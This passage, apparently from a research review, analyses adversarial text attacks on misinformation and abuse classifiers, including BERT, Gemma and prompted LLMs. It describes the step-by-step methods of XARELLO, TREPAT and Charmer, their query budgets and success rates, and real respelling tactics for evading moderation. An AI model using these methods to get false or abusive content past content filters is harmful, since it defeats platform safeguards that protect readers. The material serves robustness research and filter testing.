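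Dyrmishi and colleagues appear to have reversed the answers to their question about grammar. They asked whether the text respects the rules of grammar, so "yes" should mean that it has no errors, but they seem to have counted it as meaning that it does. They report that readers suspected 44.6% of the altered reviews with grammatical errors and 73.0% of those without, and conclude that errors don't explain why a text seems unnatural. If the answers were reversed, readers suspected 73.0% of the reviews they found ungrammatical, as one would expect. The reversal would also explain why BERT-Attack seems to have the fewest errors of the nine attacks when its reviews appear alone and the most when they appear beside the originals.

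In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mechanical Turk workers judged 100 altered texts from each dataset. Their accuracy was only 2% lower on the altered IMDB reviews than on the originals, but they found the edits easier to notice in news items, where the attack had replaced a larger share of the words.

### How few synonyms people accept

Morris and colleagues measured how much an attack's success rate falls when its altered texts must meet readers' standards. Earlier studies often asked readers how similar two texts were, but people may call two sentences similar because only one word differs, even if that word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts averaged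 3.28, and those of an earlier genetic attack averaged 2.70.

They then compared TextFooler's results before and after tightening its similarity limits and adding a grammar checker. SNLI and MNLI in the table are sets of sentence pairs, and the classifier decides whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first.

| Dataset | Meaning kept, before (1–5) | Meaning kept, after | Labels flipped, before | Labels flipped, after |
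|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The altered texts also became harder to spot. Judges who saw a mix of real and altered Rotten Tomatoes snippets told them apart 69.2% of the time before the new limits and 58.8% after, where guessing would give 50%. One attack that met the limits changed "film" to "films" in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", which changed BERT's label from negative to positive.

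Most of the fall in success came from the limit on individual words. Without it, the attack again flipped 87.1% of the IMDB labels. Dropping the limit on whole sentences raised the rate only to 45.0%, and dropping the grammar checker raised it to 15.0%. A more thorough search hardly helped. On Rotten Tomatoes, under the strict limits, a genetic search flipped 12.0% of the labels with 4,432 queries per text, while TextFooler's search flipped 10.6% with 27. The attack failed mainly because few words have a synonym that is close enough and also fools the classifier.

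Morris and colleagues conclude that classifiers are fairly robust to synonym attacks that preserve meaning and grammar. Their conclusion covers only attacks that replace single words with close neighbours in one set of word vectors. An attacker who can rephrase a whole sentence has many more options, and Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would resist careful paraphrases.

### The dispute over visible edits

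These results support researchers who think that published success rates exaggerate the danger. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* argued in 2019 that people and grammar checkers easily notice invalid words and broken syntax, so such edits are unlikely to work against a real system and are useful only for making models more robust. Dyrmishi and colleagues likewise argue that text has little effect on people if it loses its message or looks machine-made.

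Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that somebody who posts abuse wants to get past the filter and have the victim understand the message, and doesn't care whether the spelling looks odd. They therefore put fooling the detector, preserving the harmful message and using few queries ahead of keeping the edits small and the text fluent. They support this with Chinese social media posts that people could still easily read even though the writers had swapped characters or added irrelevant words.

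Many word-replacing attacks produce texts that fail by either side's standard. Chen and colleagues had three people rate how well altered texts still conveyed the harmful message, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (perfectly), using 100 pairs of texts per attack for each of two tasks. On toxic comments, BERT-Attack scored 0.35, TextFooler 0.87 and PWWS 0.94. In one comment, PWWS turned "toaster" into "wassailer", apparently because WordNet also lists "toaster" as a person who proposes a toast.

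Dyrmishi and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues mainly about misspellings. Dyrmishi's group left misspelling attacks out of its survey because readers notice them easily and spelling checkers can often reverse them. Chen's group considers such edits the most realistic kind, since anyone can make them without special software. In its ratings, a simple attack that misspells words and adds distracting ones scored 1.98 on toxic comments, and DeepWordBug scored 1.45. But heavier misspelling obscured the message, and DeepWordBug's score fell to 1.03 when the group raised the attack's strength setting from 5 to 25.

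Other studies find that people can understand visibly altered text. Readers of TextBugger's texts nearly always gave the correct label, and the contest's judges thought nearly all the edits by two teams that used homoglyphs preserved the meaning. Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026), in *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, surveyed 370 people using simulated social-media posts and found that most readers could still recognise harmful messages in visibly altered text that automatic filters missed. However, the participants knew they were looking for harmful content.

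How suspicious a misspelling looks depends partly on what readers are used to. Le and colleagues found that readers judged whether a spelling looked natural by what they had seen in comments on Reddit and YouTube. At least 50 Reddit users had written 51.6% of the misspellings that TextBugger can make of five common swear words, and 82.4% of the misspellings that Le and colleagues had collected from real posts. Readers also found texts with the collected misspellings less suspicious than texts with TextBugger's.

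### What errors cost in trust

None of these studies tested whether readers believed the altered text. Research on ordinary spelling mistakes comes closer to an answer. *Spelling Errors in Brief Computer-Mediated Texts Implicitly Lead to Linearly Additive Penalties* (Witchel, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people rated the trustworthiness of short posts about multiple sclerosis, written in the style of a health forum, from 0 to 100. Each post had zero, two or five misspellings. Two misspellings lowered the rating by 5.9 points, and five lowered it by 13.5. The content mattered more, with a gap of 28.6 points between the most and least trusted posts.

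Like many people who read a false claim, the participants were unlikely to know the facts about the disease. In a separate group of 30, nearly half mentioned spelling or grammar when explaining their ratings, while only a fifth mentioned what they already knew. *Spelling Errors and Shouting Capitalization Lead to Additive Penalties to Trustworthiness* (Witchel, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) reports an earlier experiment with 301 people, in which five misspellings led to a smaller loss of 8.9 points. Writing five words in capitals lowered ratings by 6.4 points, and doing both lowered them by 14.3.

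A few misspellings therefore make a post only somewhat less believable. The experiments used deliberately noticeable typos, but readers could still tell which word the writer meant, so the results provide little evidence about how readers would judge a short statement in which half the words are damaged.

The evidence on news articles is less consistent. NewsLab's *How grammatical errors affect perceptions of news articles* describes four experiments by Alyssa Appelman and Mike Schmierbach. Ten grammatical errors in an article lowered its perceived quality in one experiment but made no significant difference in another, with 166 people. In the other two, some participants read a version with 30 errors, and NewsLab reports that errors lowered perceived quality, credibility and informativeness. Genuine news contains mistakes too, and *Grammar, spelling error rates persist in digital news* (2017)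 found that their influence on credibility was "not so straightforward". A reader who finds one clumsy synonym in a long article may well blame careless editing.

### How much the attacker needs from the reader

How much visible edits matter depends on what the attacker wants the reader to do. Morris and colleagues mention somebody who uploads an illegal copy of a document. The people who download it know it has been altered and don't mind, as long as they can read it. By contrast, a plagiarised paper has to be grammatical, because the plagiarist wants to pass it off as original work.

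| Attacker's aim | What the reader has to do | Do visible edits matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Insult or threaten someone | Understand the message | Only if they make it hard to read |
| Share forbidden material | Read something they want to read | Very little |
| Sell something through spam or fake reviews | Trust the text enough to act on it | Yes |
| Pass off a plagiarised paper | Accept it as original work | Yes, especially bad grammar |
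| Spread false news | Believe the story and perhaps repeat it | Yes |

Chen and colleagues' argument that crude edits are good enough is therefore strongest for abuse and weakest for false news. They concede that spam and fake news work better when the text is fluent and natural. Their evidence comes mainly from toxic comments and fake product reviews, and their own simple attack had little success on news. With access only to the classifier's labels, it flipped 7.2% of them on one news dataset and 4.4% on another. They also didn't ask people to rate the altered articles.

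Even for false news, how convincing the altered text must be varies. A forum post can contain a few typos without standing out, but a story that imitates a newspaper has to look professionally edited. Someone who wants to spread a claim widely may accept that many readers will dismiss it, but if an attack changes "Donald Trump" to "Donald Hobo", the text no longer makes the original claim.

An attacker can also avoid altering the article by adding misleading comments beneath it, since some detectors use readers' comments as evidence. For *CogniDir* (2025), two graduate-level annotators checked each of 540 computer-generated comments on real and fake news, and 90.6% passed as relevant, natural and true to the intended type of manipulation. The annotators also considered whether each comment could mislead a reader, but that wasn't required to pass.

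## Attacks that work within a platform's limits

An altered story that would convince readers must still get past the platform's filter, probably in far fewer attempts than most attack programs need. Social networks don't disclose how many posts they accept from one user. Przybyła and colleagues estimate 10 to 100 a day, citing help pages from companies that make post-scheduling tools. At 50 posts a day, BERT-Attack would take about 13 days to alter an average news article against a BERT classifier, and the TextTrojaners team's attack would take ten months on one rumour thread.

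### What queries and scores are worth

With unlimited queries, BERT-Attack flipped 96% of BERT's labels on news articles. When Przybyła and colleagues allowed it 50 queries per text, it flipped none. Its success rate also fell from 44% to 5% on rumours, from 77% to 31% on fact checking and from 70% to 35% on propaganda. The drop is largest on news because BERT-Attack runs out of queries while it is still ranking the article's words.

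Trying edits at random wouldn't help, because there are too many possible combinations. *ERINIA* (Przybyła and Saggion, 2023) counts (V·N)^k ways to make k replacements in a text of N words with a dictionary of V words. With only 20 candidates for each word of a 24-word sentence, two replacements give about 230,000 possibilities.

The real limit could be lower than 50, since a platform might block an account after a few rejected posts, or higher, since an attacker can open more accounts. Misinformation researcher Rachel Moran says that when Instagram removes an account, people immediately follow its owner's backup account (quoted in Steinberg, 2021, *People are using coded language to avoid social media moderation*).

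The attacker also needs confidence scores to tell which failed edits are worth building on. A platform that only rejects the post doesn't provide them, and one that quietly shows the post to fewer people may give no response. Perspective returns scores to outsiders until it closes, but Jigsaw said it would consider requests for higher query limits only until February 2026.

### XARELLO: learning what a classifier falls for

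Most attack programs start afresh with every text. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Know Thine Enemy*, point out that large misinformation operations, such as Russia's Internet Research Agency, attack the same platforms repeatedly and can learn from experience. Their program, XARELLO, imitates this with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually learns which actions earn the most. It uses these definitions:

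- **State:** the current text, together with the label that the classifier gave the original.
- **Action:** replacing one token with one of 20 candidates that BERT suggests for that position.
- **Reward:** 1 if the label flips, and −1 for trying to replace something that isn't a word, such as padding. Otherwise, the reward is the distance that the edit moved the classifier's score towards the other label.

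For an edit that doesn't flip the label, the reward is

r = [p(x_t) − p(x_(t−1))] × [1 − 2f(x)]

Here p is the probability that the text is non-credible, x_t is the text after t edits, and f(x) is the original label, 1 for non-credible and 0 for credible. The second bracket makes the reward positive whenever the score moves in the direction the attacker wants.

Suppose a classifier labels "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" with a probability of 0.90. (The sentence is from the paper, but the numbers are invented.) Replacing "causes" with "provokes" lowers the probability to 0.75, so the reward is 0.15. Replacing "Drinking" with "Consuming" then flips the label, and the reward is 1.

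The program also has to learn that the first edit was useful because it made the second one work. It trains a neural network to estimate Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and moves each estimate towards

r + 0.5 × max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the new state and the maximum is over all the actions available there. Once the network has learned that the second edit is worth 1, it values the first at 0.15 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65.

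XARELLO's network estimates the value of every possible replacement in one pass, without sending anything to the victim classifier. BERT-Attack has to test its candidates on the victim, while a trained XARELLO sends only the text with the replacement it rates highest. If that doesn't change the label, it makes another replacement. After several failed replacements, it returns to the original text and tries a different series.

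The table gives the BODEGA scores against BERT, with the average number of queries per text in brackets. Any change of label counted as a success.

| Task | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug | XARELLO, untrained | XARELLO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.43 (80) | 0.28 (27) | 0.36 (90) | 0.51 (30) |
| Fact checking | 0.54 (147) | 0.44 (54) | 0.56 (74) | 0.77 (7) |
| Rumours | 0.18 (774) | 0.16 (233) | 0.15 (764) | 0.23 (632) |
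| News | 0.60 (648) | 0.22 (396) | 0.34 (600) | 0.34 (564) |

On fact checking, the trained version of XARELLO flipped 99.5% of the labels with about seven queries each. The untrained version did slightly better than BERT-Attack with half the queries, so some of the gain comes from how XARELLO searches. Training accounts for the drop from 74 queries to seven. Averaged over the four tasks, the trained version also beat BERT-Attack against the small recurrent network (0.68 to 0.51) and Gemma (0.58 to 0.47).

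Training hardly helped XARELLO on news. A long article fills the network's 512-token window, which gives 10,240 possible replacements. During training, XARELLO can make only five replacements before it has to start again. Five rarely flip an article's label, so it seldom earns the full reward. It flipped 58% of BERT's labels, far fewer than BERT-Attack did.

Przybyła and colleagues also read 67 propaganda sentences that the trained XARELLO had got past BERT. XARELLO often replaced only part of a word, turning "hypocritically" into "hypoclipically" and "reeling" into "poiseding". It also learned to remove emotive words, so "that type of injustice" became "that type of work". About half of these softening edits broke the grammar. They didn't read examples from fact checking, where XARELLO did best and where a small edit can easily make a false claim true, so it is unclear how many of its seven-query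 successes really fooled the classifier.

### The queries spent on learning

The published query counts exclude the queries made during training. XARELLO made 20 passes over up to 3,200 texts, with five attempts per text in each pass and one to five replacements per attempt. Each replacement requires a new score from the victim classifier, so training for fact checking takes between 320,000 and 1.6 million queries.

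Once trained, XARELLO needs about 140 fewer queries per text than BERT-Attack when attacking BERT. It would have to attack at least 2,300 texts, and possibly more than 11,000, to save as many queries as its training used. One account posting 50 times a day would need over 17 years to send even 320,000 queries, the low estimate for training, while a network of 1,000 such accounts could send them in a week. Training makes sense for a large operation that keeps attacking the same classifier, or for someone who has a copy of it. If the platform retrains its classifier, some of what XARELLO has learned may stop working.

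XARELLO also depends on scores. If the platform returned only labels, almost no replacement early in training would earn a reward, and XARELLO would have little to learn from. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025) describes an attack that avoids reinforcement learning partly for this reason. The attack uses two language-model agents, one of which revises the strategy using only the record of earlier attempts. It succeeded 30% of the time against one of the four misinformation detectors tested.

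### TREPAT: rephrasing first, querying later

TREPAT, the attack that Przybyła and colleagues tested under the 50-query limit, needs no training on the victim. It works like this:

1. Split the text into sentences, and split long sentences into phrases.
2. Ask a language model for five rephrasings of each piece.
3. Compare each rephrasing with the original and list the separate changes, each of which replaces one run of words with another. Discard changes that only add or delete words, and those that rewrite too much of the text.
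4. Apply the changes one after another using beam search, keeping the five versions that most lower the victim's confidence.
5. If the changes run out, ask for new rephrasings of the best version so far.

In the paper's example, the language model rewrites "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease." The rewrite makes three changes: "rise of" becomes "surge in", "is resulting in" becomes "has caused", and "discontent" becomes "unease". TREPAT can try them one at a time and then in combination, and one may be enough to change the classifier's decision. BERT-Attack couldn't make the first two changes as units, because it replaces single words.

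The first three steps use no queries, because the attacker runs the language model separately. Przybyła and colleagues tried six small open models with one to nine billion parameters and found little difference between them. Asking for a less formal style worked best on news, propaganda and fact checking, while a more formal style worked best on Twitter threads.

They also tested a simpler version that skips the third and fourth steps and sends each whole rephrasing to the victim classifier. The table shows the share of BERT's labels that each attack flipped with at most 50 queries per text, with the BODEGA score in brackets.

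| Task | BERT-Attack | BeamAttack | TREPAT, small changes | TREPAT, whole rephrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 35% (0.23) | 24% (0.17) | 39% (0.23) | 56% (0.16) |
| Fact checking | 31% (0.23) | 10% (0.09) | 44% (0.33) | 64% (0.38) |
| Rumours | 5% (0.03) | 4% (0.03) | 14% (0.12) | 17% (0.10) |
| News | 0% (0.00) | 0% (0.00) | 19% (0.17) | 30% (0.26) |

Rephrasing the whole text flipped more labels on every task, but in a 24-word propaganda sentence it left fewer than half of the characters in place, which lowered the score. In a long article, rewriting a few phrases alters only a small part of the text. One of the two versions of TREPAT had the highest score, or tied for it, in 15 of 16 tests across all four victim classifiers.

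Some of TREPAT's lead on news exists only because BERT-Attack uses up its queries ranking words. Przybyła and colleagues also ran a version of BERT-Attack that takes the words in random order. It flipped 11% of BERT's labels on news and 28% of the smaller Gemma model's, more than either version of TREPAT flipped there. TREPAT's whole rephrasings still scored slightly higher against Gemma because they kept more of the meaning.

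Przybyła and colleagues then varied the query limit and averaged the scores over all tasks and victim classifiers. TREPAT was clearly ahead at 10, 50 and 100 queries. BeamAttack's more thorough search gave it an advantage only once the limit reached 250. They ran BeamAttack with its smallest published settings and expect that better tuning would improve it under a tight limit.

Even with 50 queries, TREPAT left most of BERT's labels on rumours and news unchanged. It also uses the classifier's confidence score to decide which versions of a text to keep, although a caption in the paper describes the classifier's response as a binary label. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that a user would normally see only the decision. They kept the score so that platforms could use TREPAT to test their filters but attackers couldn't use it directly.

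### Did the rephrasings keep their meaning?

Two linguists compared TREPAT's texts with those of the strongest rival attack in each test, without knowing which was which. For each of 350 originals, they saw two altered versions and chose which better preserved the meaning and which sounded more natural. The table gives the share of clear choices that went to TREPAT.

| Task | Better meaning | More natural |
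|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 69% | 52% |
| News | 75% | 59% |

The linguists agreed on 75% of the meaning comparisons where both made a clear choice, and on 63% of the naturalness comparisons. With two options, chance would give about 50%, so the naturalness figures are weak evidence of any difference.

TREPAT preserved meaning better than the attacks it was compared with, but the results don't show how often it preserved meaning well enough. Those other attacks may be a low standard for comparison, since attacks that replaced single words in the 2024 contest kept the meaning in at most 14% of the texts that judges saw.

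In the published examples, BERT-Attack changed the year of *Hannah and Her Sisters* to 1987, while TREPAT kept 1986 but called the film "an american 1986 american movie". TREPAT also turned "sleipnir has eight legs" into "sleipnir has eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number, while BERT-Attack gave the mythical horse six legs. Language models also often replace crude or offensive wording with euphemisms. TREPAT filters out most of these rewrites because they stray too far from the original, so it has fewer changes to try on the crude or offensive language that misinformation often contains.

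### Misspellings from real posts

People who want to get a post past a filter can respell a word by hand and see whether it works. Le and colleagues searched 18.3 million texts and extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings that people had written. They gave each word a code based on its sound. The code ignores most vowels and treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble. "Democrats" and "demokRATs" get the same code, so the researchers' program stores them together. It then offers one as a replacement for the other if few enough characters differ.

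These spellings follow fewer fixed rules than TextBugger's. People repeat letters ("diiirty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion"), or choose letters that sound alike ("republikan"). Le and colleagues used the collected spellings in an attack that ranks words as TextBugger does. On three sets of abusive text, it flipped 71–82% of BERT's labels, compared with 76–94% for TextBugger. Against RoBERTa, which distinguishes uppercase from lowercase letters, it flipped 78–93%, compared with 72–87% for TextBugger.

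That attack also relies on scores and repeated queries, so it shows that real misspellings can fool a classifier, but not that the people who wrote them fooled one. Nobody knows how many of the 600,000 were attempts to avoid a filter, since someone who writes "diiirty" may just want emphasis. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), which describes a database of human-written misspellings, counts an altered spelling as a "perturbation" whether or not it changes a classifier's answer.

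The collection also provides little evidence about misinformation, because Le and colleagues chose their sources mainly for offensive language. Only about 99,000 of the 18.3 million texts came from a set of Twitter rumours.

### Documented cases

There are few documented cases of people respelling words to get misinformation past a filter, and most come from news reports and small studies of posts about COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 and 2022. Salon (2021) found Instagram users writing "va€€In3s" or using a syringe emoji. *Folk Theories of Avoiding Content Moderation* (Moran, Grasso and Koltai, 2022) lists altered keywords among the tactics of vaccine opponents on Instagram. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that anti-vaccine Facebook groups shared rules for avoiding moderation and members misspelled key words, left them out or posted screenshots instead of text.

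One of Steinberg's examples is close to an attack with a single query and no score. In October 2021, an Instagram user wrote "vachscenes" and added that the misspelling was meant to test whether the platform would attach its COVID-19 information sticker. Eight days later, the post still had no sticker. The test succeeded, but the post made no claim that anyone could check, so it was not a case of misinformation getting through.

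Other misspellings failed. Facebook put a "partly false information" banner on a post that misspelled Pfizer's vaccine Comirnaty as "Cominarty". Twitter said it was adding "c0vid" to its detection system after Steinberg's outlet, PolitiFact, mentioned the spelling. A trick that works may therefore stop working soon after the platform learns about it.

None of these reports measures how much the respelling helped. The campaign group Media Matters found that false vaccine posts still on Instagram often misspelled "covid" and "vaccine", perhaps to avoid detection. To show that the misspellings had protected those posts, the group would have needed to know how often removed posts contained similar misspellings.

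The practice is better documented for other kinds of content. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied spelling variation in 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders, after the platform banned searches for some of their tags. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) gives "th!nsp0", for "thinspo", as an example of the same tactic.

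The most relevant recent evidence on misinformation comes from a laboratory test in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026). The researchers wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19, altered up to about half of the words in each using seven methods, and asked seven language models whether the statements contained misinformation. Swapping characters, such as @ for a, did little to prevent detection. With about half the words respelled this way, GPT-4o-mini still caught more than 80% of the statements.

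Code words worked much better. Replacing four words with code got 80% of the statements past the same model. But when the researchers asked the model to restore the original wording, it succeeded only 40% of the time, even with just one word replaced. The researchers used models in place of human readers, so the figure is only a rough guide to what people would understand. Moran told Steinberg much the same about real posts, saying that fewer people outside the group can follow the code as it gets more cryptic.

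## Large language models as the classifier under attack

GPT-4o-mini caught most of the respelled statements in Fillies and colleagues' test, but the researchers hadn't searched for the spellings most likely to fool it. How well a large model resists such a search depends on the attack, the task, and possibly whether developers have fine-tuned the model (trained it further on labelled examples) or simply ask it for a label in a prompt.

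### Fine-tuned Gemma classifiers

Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned BODEGA's two Gemma models, which have 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They also used the base version of BERT, which has about 110 million, though their paper lists 340 million, the size of the larger version. To save computing power, they trained Gemma with QLoRA, which freezes the original parameters, stores them at reduced precision and trains a small set of added ones.

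Their abstract reports that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful than those on BERT, but this figure comes from only one task, fact checking. The table gives the highest BODEGA score from any of the eight attacks in the targeted test, which used only non-credible texts that the classifier had correctly flagged. A higher score means the classifier is more vulnerable to attack.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
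|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Propaganda | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Fact checking | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Rumours | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The 27% figure comes from the ratio of 0.52 to 0.41. Gemma 7B was much less vulnerable than BERT on news, but the two were nearly equal on propaganda, where BERT-Attack flipped 79% of BERT's labels and 78% of Gemma 7B's. When any change of label counted as a success, Gemma 7B was less vulnerable than BERT on both news and propaganda, slightly more vulnerable on fact checking and about equal on rumours. The two Gemma models allow the cleanest comparison of size because they share a design and a training method, but they show no consistent trend either.

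Even on fact checking, the result depends on comparing only the best attack. In the full results, BERT-Attack and two weaker attacks, BAE and SCPN, scored higher against Gemma 7B than against BERT, and the other five scored lower. The comparison is reasonable because a real attacker would choose the best attack, but it doesn't show that the larger model is more sensitive to edits in general. The evidence is broader on rumours, where six of the eight attacks scored higher against Gemma 7B.

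Some of the extra successes on fact checking may not be classifier errors, because BODEGA also counts cases where an edit changed the facts and the classifier correctly changed its label. A more accurate classifier is more likely to respond to such an edit, and Gemma 7B was more accurate than BERT on this task, with an F1 score of 0.97 compared with 0.94. Przybyła and colleagues examined altered texts only from attacks on BiLSTM, so their examples can't show whether the extra successes include such cases. They don't explain the effect of model size.

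Gemma 7B's advantage on news is also uncertain, because the model may lean towards calling articles hyperpartisan, which would make that label hard to remove and easy to add. BERT-Attack flipped only 55% of Gemma 7B's labels on hyperpartisan articles the model had correctly identified, compared with 95% for BERT. Across all articles, the attack flipped 75% of Gemma 7B's labels, so it must have flipped roughly 90% of those on the remaining articles.

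The larger model helped most clearly against misspellings. In the targeted test, DeepWordBug flipped 27% of BERT's labels on fact checking and 3% of Gemma 7B's. Gemma's rate was also lower than BERT's on news (5% against 20%), propaganda (29% against 64%) and rumours (31% against 56%). DeepWordBug picks its letters at random, so these results do not show how well Gemma would resist misspellings chosen by a program for their effect.

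### Charmer: searching for the right character

Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, introduced Charmer, an attack that searches for the most damaging character edits. It first places an invisible marker in every gap between characters and at both ends of the text. A text of *l* characters then has 2*l* + 1 positions, and one operation covers every kind of edit. Replacing a marker with a letter inserts that letter, replacing a letter with a marker deletes it, and replacing one letter with another substitutes it. Charmer then repeats these steps:

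1. Put a space at each position in turn and measure the effect on the classifier. If the position already holds a space, delete it instead.
2. Keep the 20 positions with the largest effect.
3. Try every character in the alphabet, as well as deletion, at each of those positions.
4. Keep the most damaging edit. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise start again from the edited text, up to a limit of ten edits for most datasets.

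It measures the effect of an edit with

L(x′) = max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′) − f_y(x′)

where f_y is the classifier's score for the correct label and f_k its score for another label. The attack succeeds once L reaches zero.

On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, each sentence has about 214 positions on average and the alphabet has 55 characters. Each round therefore takes about 214 + 20 × 56 = 1,334 queries, compared with about 12,000 for trying every character at every position. Charmer needed 1.47 edits on average to fool BERT, which takes about 2,000 queries per sentence, probably far more than a platform would allow for one post.

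Charmer reduced BERT's accuracy on SST-2 from 92.4% to zero. In one example, changing "charming" to "%harming" in "it 's a charming and often affecting journey" flipped BERT's label from positive to negative.

For large language models, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a faster version of Charmer that first looks for important tokens and then tries new characters at only one position per round. They tested it on Meta's Llama 2-Chat and the open model Vicuna, each with 7 billion parameters. The Llama prompt asked whether the review was positive or negative and ended with "The answer is", and the attack compared the probabilities of the two possible next words. The table shows the share of labels flipped on SST-2, with the faster version in the last row.

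| Attack | BERT, fine-tuned | Llama 2, prompted | Vicuna, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 68.5% | 41.9% | 23.0% |
| DeepWordBug | 81.4% | 50.8% | 30.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 69.6% | 57.9% | 32.3% |
| BAE | 66.4% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| TextFooler | 95.2% | 85.8% | – |
| Charmer | 100% | 95.5% | 91.9% |

The table omits TextFooler's result on Vicuna because all four published numbers are identical to those for Llama 2 on another task, which suggests a copying error.

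Every older attack did worse against the prompted models than against BERT, in some cases by more than half. Charmer did almost as well against the prompted models as against BERT, with an average of about 2.5 edits per sentence. The larger models' resistance to TextBugger and DeepWordBug therefore seems to reflect the limits of those attacks more than any general protection against misspellings.

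Abad Rocamora and colleagues argue that editing characters preserves meaning more easily than replacing words. This is probably true of most of their film-review examples, but their attack, Charmer, has no rule protecting short words or first letters. It changed "not" to "Got" in a sentence about articles that "are not able to be searched", which removed the negation. Charmer also needs the probability of each label, and its examples transfer poorly between models. At best, about 55% of the examples made against one model fooled another, and on a set of news items fewer than 10% did.

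### Synonyms against prompted models

SEP-Attack, the synonym attack that builds its examples on other models, doesn't need the victim model's output probabilities. Liu and colleagues also ran it against three prompted models, again with up to ten versions of each text, using Yelp reviews for sentiment and AG News for classifying news by topic. The accuracies under attack below are calculated from the published success rates.

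| Model | Yelp: before | Yelp: under attack | AG News: before | AG News: under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 97.1% | 7% | 93.0% | 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 94.2% | 33% | 81.6% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.6% | 25% | 75.0% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.0% | 34% | 82.4% | 56% |

The prompted models kept more of their accuracy than BERT, but they still mislabelled at least one version of most Yelp reviews. Random variation in their answers can explain only a small part of this, because an older attack that also had ten tries flipped 9.1% of Llama 3's labels on Yelp, compared with 65.0% for SEP-Attack.

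It is less clear whether the prompted models are more robust than BERT. Liu and colleagues built their adversarial examples using four smaller models, two of which, ALBERT and RoBERTa, are closely related to BERT. Examples that fool those two are likely to fool BERT too. Llama and GPT-3.5 differ more from the four models, so part of their advantage may disappear if an attacker builds examples using models more like them.

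Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, attacked the more recent GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, also by replacing words with synonyms. Their program first has the victim model label 50 texts, then sorts them into three groups by content and label and trains a small substitute model to recognise the groups. For each new text, it finds the group furthest away in meaning and replaces the words that most strongly push the substitute towards that group. It stops when the substitute's output changes or the text differs too much from the original.

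With one query per text, the attack changed an average of 41.4% of the two models' labels on film reviews and 45.5% on tweets classified by emotion. With five versions of each text, both figures rose to about 69%. The query counts exclude the 50 texts labelled at the start, but an attacker needs those labels only once, regardless of the number of attacks.

These rates overstate how often the models got the overall sentiment wrong. The film reviews had five possible labels, from "very negative" to "very positive", and any change of label counted as a success, so a change from "very positive" to "positive" would count the same as one from "very positive" to "very negative". Charmer's results on SST-2, which has only two labels, don't have this problem.

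Much stronger models have since replaced all the prompted models in these tests. The results show that a model could label sentiment accurately in 2024 or 2025 and still be easy to fool, but they don't show how often the same attacks would succeed today.

### Random typos are a much easier test

Large models look more robust in tests with random typos. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, from 2026, examined models that make quick decisions on tasks such as medical triage and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Putting typos in 20% of the characters changed 16.0% of the answers from a model with 0.8 billion parameters, 8.0% from one with 4 billion and 6.0% from one with 9 billion.

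The effect of typos also depended on the kind of text. For the smallest model, the same typos changed 28% of the answers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts, but at most 3% on the triage cases. The audit attributes the difference to the number of clues in the text. A patient description mentions several symptoms that suggest the same answer, so some remain recognizable despite the typos, while the relation between two short sentences may depend on a single word.

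However, a model's size and accuracy do not reliably predict its robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) prompted 41 open models to identify what a user wanted from a short command. Among the 28 reasonably accurate models, typos lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 26 percentage points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct had the highest accuracy on clean text, 71.8%, but lost nearly nine times as many points as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is about the same size. The study used 500 commands and one random set of typos, so the newer model's 1.3-point loss represents only six or seven commands, and its rank could easily change with different typos.

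The OLMo models tested in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* lost fewer than ten points of accuracy when judging whether one sentence follows from another, even at a typo rate of 70%.

Charmer's success with two or three characters is compatible with these results. If each possible one-character edit had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping a model's label, a random typo would almost never change the label. But the full version of Charmer tries 1,120 edits in each round, and if their effects were independent, at least one would flip the label 67% of the time. The effects are not actually independent, and Charmer does better than chance because it chooses the positions first.

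### Why recovering the word may not save the label

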